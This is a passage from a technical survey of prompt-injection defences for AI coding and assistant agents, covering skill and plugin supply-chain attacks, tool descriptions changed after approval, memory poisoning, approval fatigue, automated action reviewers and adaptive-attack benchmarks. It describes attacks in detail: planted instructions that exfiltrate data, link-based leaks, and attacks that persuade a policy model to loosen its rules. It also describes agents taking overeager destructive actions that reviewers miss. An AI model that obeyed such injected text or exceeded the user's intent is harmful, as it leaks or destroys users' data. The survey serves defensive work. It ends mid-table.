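| Model | Attacks: no control | Attacks: CaMeL-style | Attacks: Progent-style | Tasks: no control | Tasks: CaMeL-style | Tasks: Progent-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 48.5 | 41.5 | 43.5 |
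| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7 | 31.9 | 30.5 | 23.6 | 25.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5 | 55.2 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 25.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 27.1 | – | – | – |

Neither control produced a measurable gain in security. In nine of the ten comparisons, the margins of error overlapped. In the tenth, the attack rate rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the Progent-style control. That model's starting rate may be misleadingly low because a spending limit cut its runs short in the main test, and the researchers warn against reading its low attack rate there as robustness. The Progent-style control also reduced the share of tasks completed by about two-thirds or more on three of the four models with figures.

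Nguyen and colleagues say these conclusions apply only to their own adaptations of CaMeL and Progent, not to every version. This caution is especially important for CaMeL, because the adapted agent read all the untrusted text itself and the check's only input was the agent's commands.

INFUSE's scoring may also understate the benefit. These figures come from the judge, which reads the agent's reasoning as well as its actions and is instructed to count even partial compliance as a compromise. An agent that adopted the attacker's goal could therefore count as compromised even if the control blocked every harmful command. Comparing what changed in the container would be a fairer test of controls that act on commands.

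One added defence, Meta-SecAlign, did lower the judge's score. This version of Meta's Llama models, trained to resist injections, reduced attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% on a small model and from 29.6% to 7.8% on a larger one. These results don't show that training is the better approach in general, because INFUSE's attacks were fixed in advance, and Nasr and colleagues broke the same defence with adaptive attacks.

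The scaffold also made a difference. The researchers took 456 attacks that had worked on their shell agent and repeated them in Claude Code or Codex with the same model. Only 102 (22.4%) worked again. Part of this drop probably has nothing to do with security. Some attacks would have failed on a second attempt in the original scaffold too, and GPT-4o-mini completed only 13.6% of the user's tasks in Codex, so it may also have been unable to carry out the attacker's tasks.

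The results are weak evidence against CaMeL and Progent but a useful warning about applying such controls to a shell. A rule for a payment tool can refer to the tool's recipient field, but a shell command has no such field. The destination may be in an argument, in a script the command runs, or in a file the script reads. A checker would have to predict what a program will do from a line of text, which is impossible in general, so it ends up either strict enough to block ordinary work or lenient enough to let attacks through.

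CapScope shows that permission checks can still work for coding when the task is as narrow as fixing a small bug. For larger jobs, developers can let the agent run code freely in a sandbox that holds no credentials, and give it a separate structured tool for each action that affects the outside world, such as publishing a package or pushing a commit. The tool has a field for the destination, so ordinary code can check it.

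## Checking plugins, skills, tool descriptions and memory

A structured tool protects the user only if its definition is honest, and agents load many definitions that strangers wrote. FIDES trusts tool descriptions, and most other designs also assume that the scaffold's own parts are trustworthy. That assumption is doubtful for at least four of them:

| Part | What it contains | Why a change lasts |
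|---|---|---|
| Skill | Instructions for one kind of task, often with scripts | The agent reads the instructions again whenever it uses the skill |
| Tool description | Text from an MCP server about what a tool does and how to call it | The model receives it in every session that uses the server |
| Plugin | A package of skills, MCP servers and other components | It stays installed and may update itself |
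| Configuration and memory | Project instructions, settings and notes from earlier sessions | The agent loads them when a new session starts |

This text carries more authority than a web page because the agent needs to act on it. A model can treat a web page as information only, but a skill is useless unless the model follows it. Tool descriptions have to affect which tools the model calls, and project instructions state what the user wants so that the user doesn't have to repeat it. A plugin may not even need to influence the model. GitHub's documentation for its Copilot agent lists "hooks" among a plugin's possible components, and these can run commands automatically at set points in a session.

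Zheng and colleagues point out that all these sources enter the model's input with the same standing as the user's request. A skill for extracting tables can therefore influence where the agent sends them, which should be the user's decision.

### Malicious skills in public registries

In late January 2026, the security company Koi Security began auditing ClawHub, the main public registry of skills for the OpenClaw agent. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. The attackers named their skills in the style of popular ones and inflated the download counts. The skills installed programs that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill, and no marketplace checked publishers'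 identities, so each attempt took the attackers almost no effort.

Researchers call this campaign ClawHavoc. *SkillGate* (2026) puts its share at roughly 20% of the skills then listed, but the registry was small and growing quickly. Li, Guo and colleagues counted 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March (*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, 2026). The same 1,184 skills would have been 2.4% of that total.

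Scans give other figures, but they count warnings, not confirmed attacks. *Technical Report* (2026), a survey of threats from skills, analysed 3,984 skills from ClawHub and found at least one critical warning for 13.4% of them. The most common critical warning was for a suspicious download, which 10.9% of ClawHub's skills triggered, though some of those downloads may be harmless. The warning for prompt injection appeared on 2.6%. All the skills that the researchers confirmed as malicious contained malicious code, and 91% also contained prompt injection. None of the top 100 skills on another registry, skills.sh, triggered a critical warning.

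Results also vary by scanner. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners that had each checked the same 61,990 ClawHub skills and found that they disagreed on 23,702 (38%). Outsiders can't easily tell which scanner was right. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) released scanner results for 67,453 skills, including some that people had verified as malicious, but withheld the labels identifying them. The share of flagged skills is therefore a poor estimate of the share that are malicious. The ClawHavoc count is more reliable, but it covers only one campaign and is a minimum.

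### Honest skills with flaws

A skill can also be dangerous when its author meant no harm. For example, a travel skill might tell the agent to run a script that takes a city name as input, and the agent might get that name from an email. If the script handles the name carelessly, an attacker who wrote the email can run code on the user's machine.

Li and colleagues looked for such flaws across ClawHub and confirmed by hand that 315 skills let the agent's input reach a function that runs commands or code. They exploited 21 of the 22 flaws they sampled in a sandbox. They then gave a live agent 200 flagged skills and content with planted instructions. The attacker's code ran in 48.5% of these cases, but it reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5.0%. In almost all the other cases where it ran, the agent's own shell treated part of the attacker's text as a command before the skill had started.

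Fixing the skills would therefore have prevented few of these attacks. Li and colleagues recommend that scaffolds stop passing a skill's arguments through a shell. This would protect against shell injection much as parameterised queries protect against SQL injection.

The study also suggests that warnings about outdated libraries deserve less attention. About half of the skills whose dependencies the researchers could check relied on a library version with a publicly known flaw, but the agent's input could reach the flawed function in only 3.0% of those skills.

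### Plugin4Shell

A safe plugin can become malicious after review if its author changes it or an attacker takes over its repository. *Plugin4Shell*, published by AIR, a company that secures agent add-ons, mentions earlier research in which 925 skills already in use were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents.

Marketplaces try to prevent this by *pinning*. A marketplace's catalogue records the commit hash of the plugin version that a reviewer approved. Git computes this 40-character identifier from the version's contents and history, so changing the code changes the hash. GitHub's documentation describes pinned installations as "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves", meaning that the repository's owner can't swap the code by overwriting a branch's history or pointing a tag or branch at a different version.

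On 17 September 2026, AIR's researchers Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman disclosed that four coding agents did not enforce this. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all asked Git for the pinned version but never verified that they had received it. A Git branch, which is a separate line of work, can have a name that looks exactly like a commit hash. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could use such a name, or a slightly different confusion between names in Gemini CLI, to deliver different code. The agent reported that it had installed the approved version, and the attacker's code ran with the user's permissions.

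*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a one-line check that compares the version received with the pinned version and stops the installation if they differ. A marketplace can't add this check for the agent, because it is the agent that uses the pin to fetch the files.

| Agent | Response by late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
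| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it |

AIR had told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages and found the Codex fix in OpenAI's public changelog. The fix isn't in Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.179, although Anthropic confirmed it to AIR. Digital Matters also found no security advisory from any vendor and no CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software flaw. An organisation that relies on advisories and CVE numbers to decide when to update would have had no reason to update quickly.

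The millions of affected agents in AIR's headline are a poor guide to how many an attacker could have reached, because the attacker first had to control the repository of a plugin that people used. AIR also acknowledges that GitHub rejects branch names that look like hashes, so the main version of the attack should not work on plugins hosted there, though the Gemini CLI version could. AIR calls the attack "zero-click", but *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) specifies that this applies when automatic updates are on. Copilot automatically updates plugins from its built-in marketplace, but the user or an administrator has to turn on automatic updates for other marketplaces.

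AIR sells a marketplace and a filter that it says protected its customers, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. The fixes from OpenAI and Anthropic are still good evidence that the flaw was real.

### Pinning, signing and review

In its guidance on Claude Code plugins, the software company Red Hat (2026) warns that reinstalling an unpinned plugin fetches whatever is in the repository's default branch at that moment, so one malicious change can reach everyone who reinstalls.

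A verified pin guarantees that the user gets the files the reviewer saw. It doesn't make those files safe, and it doesn't cover anything those files download later, as with the setup script in 0DIN's demonstration. Pinning a skill also preserves any flaws it already has until someone reviews a newer version. Li and colleagues found that 78.3% of skills that relied on a flawed library version had done so since the day they were published, when the flaw was already public.

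*Signing* lets software check who approved a file. An author signs the file with a secret key, and the agent checks the signature with a matching public key. Molecule AI, a small agent platform, plans to have authors sign each tool's name, description and input format, and to store hashes to detect changes. This would stop an attacker who could edit a plugin's files without having the author's key, but a malicious author could still sign a malicious tool. Signing would have made ClawHavoc harder only if the registry had also checked who owned each key.

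That leaves review, which is difficult because many skills contain no code. In Li and colleagues' snapshot, 55.7% were purely natural language, so an ordinary malware scanner had no program to analyse. Even when a skill has installation scripts, the danger is often in its instructions. Risky installation commands appeared 6.6 to 22.8 times as often in the instruction files as in the scripts, and the agent reads the instruction file every time it uses the skill.

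Automated review also varies a lot in accuracy. When Li and colleagues checked their scanner's warnings by hand, they confirmed 95.0% of those about one well-known dangerous command in installation instructions, but only 5.1% of those about skills that print passwords or keys. Their manual work took about two person-months, and the registry has added thousands of skills since.

### Tool descriptions that change after approval

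A pin can't control a remote MCP server, because the server's owner can change what it sends at any time. In April 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated how an attacker could use this. Its test server first offered a harmless tool that returned a daily fact. After the user approved the tool, the server replaced the tool's description with one containing hidden instructions. These made the agent use a separate, trusted WhatsApp tool to send the user's message history to the attacker. The agent only had to read the new description, not call the attacker's tool.

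Clients already had some of what they needed to notice the change. MCP lets a server announce that its list of tools has changed, and since March 2025 the specification has directed clients to distrust a server's claims about how its tools behave unless they trust the server. Later revisions that year added security guidance and stricter rules for signing in to servers, but left each client to decide whether a changed description needed new approval. Invariant Labs released a scanner that stores hashes of descriptions and reports changes.

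The code editor Cursor made a related change in July 2025, after Check Point found that the editor kept trusting a server's configuration even when someone had edited it. Cursor now asks the user for approval again when the configuration changes. This catches a new command for starting a server on the user's machine, but a remote server can send a new tool description without changing the configuration.

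Asking users to approve a tool again when its description changes helps only if they can recognise a bad description, and legitimate updates may train them to approve without reading. It also misses changes to a tool's code that leave the description alone. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that an MCP server for sending email had started copying every message to the server's author after fifteen harmless versions. Users would have seen no suspicious new description.

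IntentCap accepts a destination only from the user's request, which limits what a changed tool description can do even if nobody notices the change. It should block the message in the WhatsApp case, because the attacker's number did not come from the user. But it couldn't detect a server secretly copying emails that the user wanted to send.

### Separate permissions for each skill

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, propose treating a skill like a phone app, which has to declare the permissions it needs. Most agents simply show the model a list of installed skills and let it load whichever seems useful. SkillGuard adds four steps:

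1. The skill's author writes a manifest listing its permissions, such as reading source code or contacting an outside service.
2. When the agent loads the skill, SkillGuard combines the manifest with the workspace's default rules and the user's earlier approvals.
3. SkillGuard checks each tool call against the result and refuses anything that no rule allows. For a shell command, a small agent first works out which permissions the command and its scripts need.
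4. If a permission is sensitive, the user can allow the action once, allow it for the session or refuse it.

Pan and colleagues tested this on three coding agents with SkillInject, a benchmark of skills containing planted instructions.

| Planted instructions | Attack success without SkillGuard | Attack success with SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Blended into the skill's purpose | 35.3% | 20.7% |
| Obvious | 36.7% | 18.0% |

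The agents used 24.7% more tokens on average. Task completion held up on Claude Code and Gemini CLI and fell slightly on Codex.

About half or more of the attacks that worked before still worked with SkillGuard, so its results are much weaker than the best ones for permission checks on structured tools. The permissions are probably too broad. They covered 99.93% of the kinds of object that 1,260 real skills used, but a permission to contact outside services doesn't limit which ones. Pan and colleagues accept that some high-risk permissions need lists of allowed values. A malicious author can also request more permissions than the skill needs and hope the user agrees.

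SkillGuard checks actions against one policy for the whole session, so a malicious skill may be able to use a permission that another skill added. Running each skill with its own model and memory, as IsolateGPT does for apps, would separate skills better but make it harder for them to work together.

### Configuration and memory

An attacker doesn't have to publish anything if a hijacked agent can write to files it will later obey. Adversa AI's *Claude Code Agent Security Risks* notes that Claude Code takes instructions from a project file called `CLAUDE.md` and loads memory from earlier sessions at startup. If an injection in an email gets the agent to add a line to either, deleting the email won't undo the attack. Such files are also effective entry points, as `AGENTS.md` was in the tests of CapScope.

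In 2024, Johann Rehberger showed that untrusted content could make ChatGPT save a false memory with instructions that made it send the user's later conversations to an outside server. OpenAI blocked the route used to send the data, but untrusted content could still create memories.

Write protection like that in Codex and Claude Code's sandbox works fairly well for configuration, which agents seldom need to change. Copilot also ignores repository settings that turn on automatic updates for a marketplace, and a plugin's skill can't replace a project skill with the same name. But these protections can't make a project's instruction file trustworthy if a stranger wrote the repository, or if a maintainer accepted a stranger's change to it.

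Memory is harder to protect because the agent has to write to it to remember anything new. The scaffold could ask the user before saving each note, but a note can look harmless when the user approves it and still affect a task weeks later. The scaffold could also label each note with the source of its contents. If it extended the rules that FIDES applies within a session to later sessions, a note based on a stranger's email would remain untrusted when the agent loaded it again, and the agent could not make a payment based on it. The agent would have to keep untrusted notes out of the planner's context, or every new session would start out untrusted.

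## Human approval and limits on combined powers

Many of these designs ask a person to decide when their rules don't settle whether to allow an action. Progent can ask someone before it loosens a policy, SkillGuard asks before a skill uses a sensitive permission, and Claude Code originally asked before every file change and almost every command. These requests can stop a hijacked agent only if the user refuses the harmful action. Developers can also limit which powers an agent holds at the same time, so that a hijacked agent lacks something the attack needs.

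### What an approval request needs to work

An approval request protects users only if they can see what the action will really do, understand it, and have enough time and attention to refuse. 0DIN's demonstration repository is a hard test because the harmful step looked like routine setup.

A request to run that project's setup script could not have shown the command that the script later fetched, so a developer who approved the request would have let the computer run a command they had not seen.

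Scaffolds can also ask for approval too late, or not at all. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest one, Claude Code read a repository's settings as it started up and ran a command in them before showing the user the question "Do you trust this folder?" Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let its agent email the user's own inbox without approval. Willison explains that these emails could include images from outside servers, so opening an email could leak links to the user's files.

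Users need expertise to understand the action they are asked to approve. Anthropic assumes that most Claude Code users can read a shell command, but does not assume this of people using Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. It therefore designed Cowork to run code in a virtual machine. Expertise helps less when the harmful step is one the user expects, such as running a new project's setup script.

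Sometimes the user has asked for the harmful step. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested this by emailing a colleague a ready-made prompt that read like routine instructions. It included a step for Claude Code to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server, which Claude did in 24 of 25 runs. If asked for approval, the colleague would only have been confirming a task they had just pasted in. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network access work in this situation.

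Setting up a project can also take dozens of commands, and the developer usually has other work to do. Approval requests don't protect a user who has stopped reading them, even if they are easy to read.

### How people answer approval requests

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure, in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was 93%. Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so these figures don't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they are willing to refuse when they engage with the question. Some of those rejections will be unrelated to safety, though, because people also reject plans when they want the work done differently.

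A controlled study gives better evidence of *approval fatigue*, the tendency to pay less attention to approval requests as their number grows. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work without telling them what the study measured. Partway through, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

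The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake couldn't harm them, and developers might take more care on their own machines. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing approval requests. But the command was obviously dangerous, and someone who approves it is unlikely to catch a setup script that looks normal.

Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had approved every command beginning with "python". That permission covers almost any action, because the agent can write a Python program to carry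 it out.

### What replaces approval

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. The remaining requests increasingly go to a model.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but a separate reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user about the other three.

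Claude Code has a similar feature called auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. The table compares the two. An "overeager" action goes beyond what the user wanted, with no attacker involved.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Shell commands, web requests and other actions that could do harm | Actions that would leave the sandbox |
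| What happens after a refusal | The agent tries another way, and the user takes over after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total | The agent tries another way, and the scaffold stops it after repeated refusals |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Attempted leaks or injections missed | 5.7% of synthetic leaks | 0.7% of synthetic injections |

The miss rates come from the companies' own tests, which differ too much for a fair comparison. Auto mode's figures are from March 2026, and Anthropic has strengthened the mode since.

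Auto mode's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Instructions planted in tool results therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and a hijacked agent can't use its explanations to get an action approved. The reviewer can still misjudge what the user agreed to. In most of the wrongly approved actions that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but treated a vague remark, such as a request to "clean up" some work, as permission for a destructive command.

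Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands that the human testers saw. It very probably does better than a tired user, as Willison accepts. But he points out that 11% still got through, and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which the agent follows a project's instructions to run a malicious package that looks like part of the test setup. 0DIN demonstrated a similar attack.

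Anthropic also commissioned a test in which three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 injection attempts, and none succeeded. The result is little evidence about auto mode itself, because the attacks had been tuned to an older model and, on average, only 0.09% of them succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the extra safeguards.

Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which an attacker could mislead Auto-review, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* notes that the reviewer checks only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which is sensible because a person who gets two requests a week has time to read them.

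### The lethal trifecta

If neither users nor models can reliably refuse a harmful action, a developer can make sure that the agent never has everything an attacker needs. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three powers that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate with the outside world

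To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs untrusted content to carry the instructions, private data to take, and outside communication to send it out. Removing any one of them stops the theft. Willison's example is a GitHub MCP server that provided all three by itself. It could read public issues that anyone can file, read private repositories, and create publicly visible pull requests.

Users can also create the trifecta without noticing, by adding an email tool from one source and a web tool from another. No vendor reviews the combination, so Willison advises users to avoid the trifecta entirely.

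Willison thinks outside communication is usually the easiest of the three to remove, because the agent stays useful without it. Removing it completely is harder, though, because an agent communicates whenever it opens a web address. The address can contain data, and the server's owner can read it. Anthropic tried to prevent this in its Claude chatbot by letting the web tool open only addresses that came from the user, from a search or from a page it had already fetched. But the researcher Ayush Paul built a site where the agent's choice of links spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

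A list of approved destinations can fail in the same way. Claude Cowork had to contact Anthropic's own servers, and a hidden instruction in a file could make it upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network check allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic now treats approving a domain as permitting everything that anyone can do through it.

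### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of harm. It states that, within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrusted inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something, such as a file, a booking or a database. An agent that needs all three properties should not run without human approval or another reliable check on its actions.

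Meta illustrates the rule with an assistant that reads and answers a user's email. A spam message could make it collect private emails and send them to an attacker. The developer could let the assistant read only mail from trusted senders (removing A), run it in a test environment with no real data (removing B), or let it write only to trusted recipients unless the user has checked the draft (removing C). Meta gives three more examples:

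| Agent | Properties it keeps | How the developer limits the other one |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | The user confirms bookings and payments, and the agent can't open web addresses it made up |
| Web research assistant | A and C | The browser runs in a sandbox with no logged-in accounts, and the agent gets little private information |
| Internal coding agent | B and C | A filter admits only data from trusted authors |

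In most of these examples, the developer restricts the third property rather than removing it. The travel assistant can still spend money, and its safety depends on the user reading the confirmation. The coding agent's safety depends on how well its filter works.

An agent may also change its properties during a session. Meta suggests that an agent could browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Dongol's proof supports this order if the agent starts with no private data. But the agent may already have read an injection, so it would also have to lose the ability to change those systems. Otherwise, the attacker could damage them without communicating. Starting a new session removes the risk only if the agent doesn't load notes that a stranger influenced in an earlier session.

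### An agent that can delete files but holds no secrets

Suppose an agent reads web pages and can delete files in a shared folder. It has no private data and can't send anything out, so the lethal trifecta, which concerns data theft, doesn't apply. But an instruction planted on a web page could still make the agent delete the whole folder.

The Rule of Two also seems to permit it, since the agent has A and C but apparently not B. Meta's original diagram labelled this combination "safe". Willison (2025) objected in *New prompt injection papers* that untrusted input and the ability to change things can do harm even without private data, and that adding an exception would spoil the rule's simplicity.

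Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes access to any sensitive system, even one that holds nothing private. An agent without B can change things freely, but only things that don't matter to the user's security, such as files in a tight sandbox. If people depend on the shared folder, the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. Meta also changed the label in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

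This reply works, but it complicates the rule. An agent that can change something important necessarily has access to it, so any agent with C also has B. When the risk is damage rather than theft, the rule therefore has only two conditions, and an agent that reads untrusted text should not change anything important without supervision. The developer still has to decide what is important, and may overlook a folder because it contains nothing confidential.

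### When an agent needs all three

The main objection to both ideas is that many useful agents need all three powers. An email assistant, for example, needs to read strangers' mail, see the inbox and send replies. Meta proposes supervising such agents, which brings back approval requests and their weaknesses. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly, and that approval can be disruptive or ineffective for an agent working in the background. It hopes that other models will eventually do the supervising, as they now do in Claude Code and Codex. But a reviewing model can make mistakes, so supervising an agent that has all three powers doesn't protect it as firmly as removing one would.

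An agent with only two of the powers can also cause harm that the rule doesn't cover. If it reads a stranger's web page and the user's private files, it can give the user false advice without sending anything. Meta classes misinformation in a reply as a lower-consequence outcome. That is fair for a wrong restaurant recommendation, but less so for a false account number to which the user then sends money. Meta also says the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't replace it.

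Counting an agent's powers is cruder than checking permissions or labeling data, but a developer can do it in a few minutes before building anything, and it doesn't require a model to interpret the user's request.

### Restricted modes in products

Some products let users turn off some of an agent's powers. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in February 2026, for people such as executives and security staff at prominent organisations, and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that web browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off deep research, agent mode and file downloads, and it stops users from giving network access to code that ChatGPT writes in its editor.

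Lockdown Mode mainly removes outside communication. ChatGPT can still read private data and untrusted text, and OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can therefore distort an answer. Willison likes the design because its enforcement doesn't depend on a model. He also infers that ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

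The logged-out mode of OpenAI's Atlas browser instead removes the agent's access to the user's credentials. The agent can still visit live websites and act on them, but if it is hijacked, it can't reach the user's bank or email through the browser. This makes the mode suitable for research on the open web, while Lockdown Mode is better for work on confidential documents. For sensitive sites that require a login, Atlas launched with a "Watch Mode", which was meant to pause the agent whenever the user looked away from the tab. When Willison tried it on GitHub and a banking site in October 2025, the agent carried on after he switched to another application.

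OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels are weaker than either restriction. They warn users about features such as network access in Codex, but the user still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

Lockdown Mode also has gaps. It doesn't affect Codex's network access, and in workplaces with managed accounts it doesn't automatically turn off connected apps. Administrators have to choose which apps and actions to allow, and OpenAI advises against letting an app write anything an attacker might be able to see. On a personal account, the user can turn the mode off for a single chat. People will be most tempted to do that when it blocks something they think they need, and they may think so because of something they read in an attacker's document.

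## How the defences hold against attackers who adapt

A defence that stops nearly every static attack can still be easy for an adaptive attacker to beat. AgentDojo's standard attack is one hand-written template in which only the attacker's goal changes. A filter may learn to recognise the template's wording and miss the same request phrased differently.

A low attack success rate can also be due to the model rather than the defence. In one set of tests, the template succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any added defence would have looked almost perfect. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) suspect in *AgentDyn* that developers have trained many newer models on the common templates.

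Nasr and colleagues avoided these problems by tailoring attacks to each defence. But all twelve defences they broke worked on the prompt, the model or the text it reads, so their results don't show how well designs like CaMeL and Progent resist tailored attacks.

### AutoDojo

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, June 2026, since revised) tested ten defences, including four that restrict the agent's actions, on five main models. It keeps the simulated environments of AgentDojo and AgentDyn but replaces their fixed attack template with attacks that adapt to the defended agent. The main results cover 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments. They exclude the office environment because agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in over half of its cases.

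The simulated attacker learns only whether an attack succeeded, not which defence is running or what the user asked for, and it has only six rounds to improve its text. The same text also has to work on agents carrying out different requests, as it would if someone planted it in a hotel review. This attacker is much weaker than the one in the study by Nasr and colleagues, so a defence that fails this test has a serious weakness, and passing doesn't rule out failure on a harder test.

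The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, an old and easily fooled model on which differences between defences are easy to see. The last column gives the share of user tasks completed when there is no attack.

| Defence | How it works | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Warns the model before each tool result | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
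| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Checks calls against a plan | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | Checks where values came from | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
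| CaMeL | Tracks data through a program | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard's results show most clearly how a static test can mislead. It blocked every static attack on all five models, but more than a quarter of adaptive attacks got past it on GPT-4o-mini. It also removed so much legitimate text that the agent completed about a third fewer tasks. On DeepSeek v4 Pro, a stronger model that the researchers tested separately, 8.2% of adaptive attacks beat PIGuard, a higher success rate than the static template had against the same model without any filter.

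The four designs that restrict actions held up much better. Adaptive attacks at least doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT on every model, to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, making it the weakest of the four in that respect. This fits DRIFT's partial reliance on models, which an attacker can try to mislead. CaMeL let through no more than 1.8% of attacks on any model. All of its failures were in the travel environment, where some attacks only try to get the agent to recommend a particular hotel. Those attacks probably account for most of the failures, since CaMeL doesn't try to protect the text of a reply.

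Some adaptive scores are lower than the static ones because the researchers required every adaptive attack to be new, which ruled out the template even when it worked better. A real attacker could use whichever worked, so the higher of the two scores is the better estimate of the risk.

### What the protection costs

CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. On DeepSeek v4 Flash, the share of completed tasks fell from 89.5% to 38.6%. DRIFT lowered completion by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, though on Gemini 2.5 Flash the agent completed slightly more tasks with DRIFT than without it. Progent lowered completion by 4 to 11 points.

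Whether a defence justifies that loss of utility depends on how resistant the model already is. Only 1.8% of adaptive attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. CaMeL reduced this to 0.5% but lowered utility by 30 points. That is a small gain for a large loss, but the low starting rate reflects an attacker with little information and few attempts. A developer whose agent can move large sums should worry more about an attacker who keeps trying, and the results for Claude and GPT models on Gray Swan's benchmark show how much persistence can help.

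ROPE and Progent had the best balance in these tests. Some of the people behind AutoDojo also built ROPE, PIGuard and DRIFT, so ROPE's good result needs more caution than the poor results for the other two. In the AutoDojo tests on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, the agent using ROPE completed 43.3% of tasks, and 2.1% of static attacks succeeded. Both figures are higher than those Ma and colleagues reported when they introduced ROPE. A different choice of router could explain this.

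AutoDojo may understate what an attacker could do to Progent and DRIFT. To save money, the researchers adapted the attacks to versions with a cheaper helper model, then measured them against versions with GPT-4o. They also ran each test once and advise against drawing conclusions from small differences. More rounds helped the attacker only a little. Against PIGuard, the attack success rate rose from 26.0% after two rounds to 30.8% after twelve.

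Among several published adaptive attacks given the same budget, AutoDojo's was the strongest or tied for strongest against every defence except DRIFT. A defence that withstands one adaptive attack may therefore fail against another. Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request left more to be decided by outside text, though this was mainly true of the weaker defences.

### LaunchSafe's test of Progent

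Progent uses a model to update its policy. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe tested Progent with an attack meant to persuade that model to loosen the policy. Progent's creators had tried this with GPT-4o, and between 0.5% and 4.2% of their attacks succeeded.

LaunchSafe used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write its policies. The tests paired the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments with every attacker goal and ran each pair three times. The table's figures for tasks completed come from runs with the standard attack present.

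| Environment | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Adaptive attack success, Progent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
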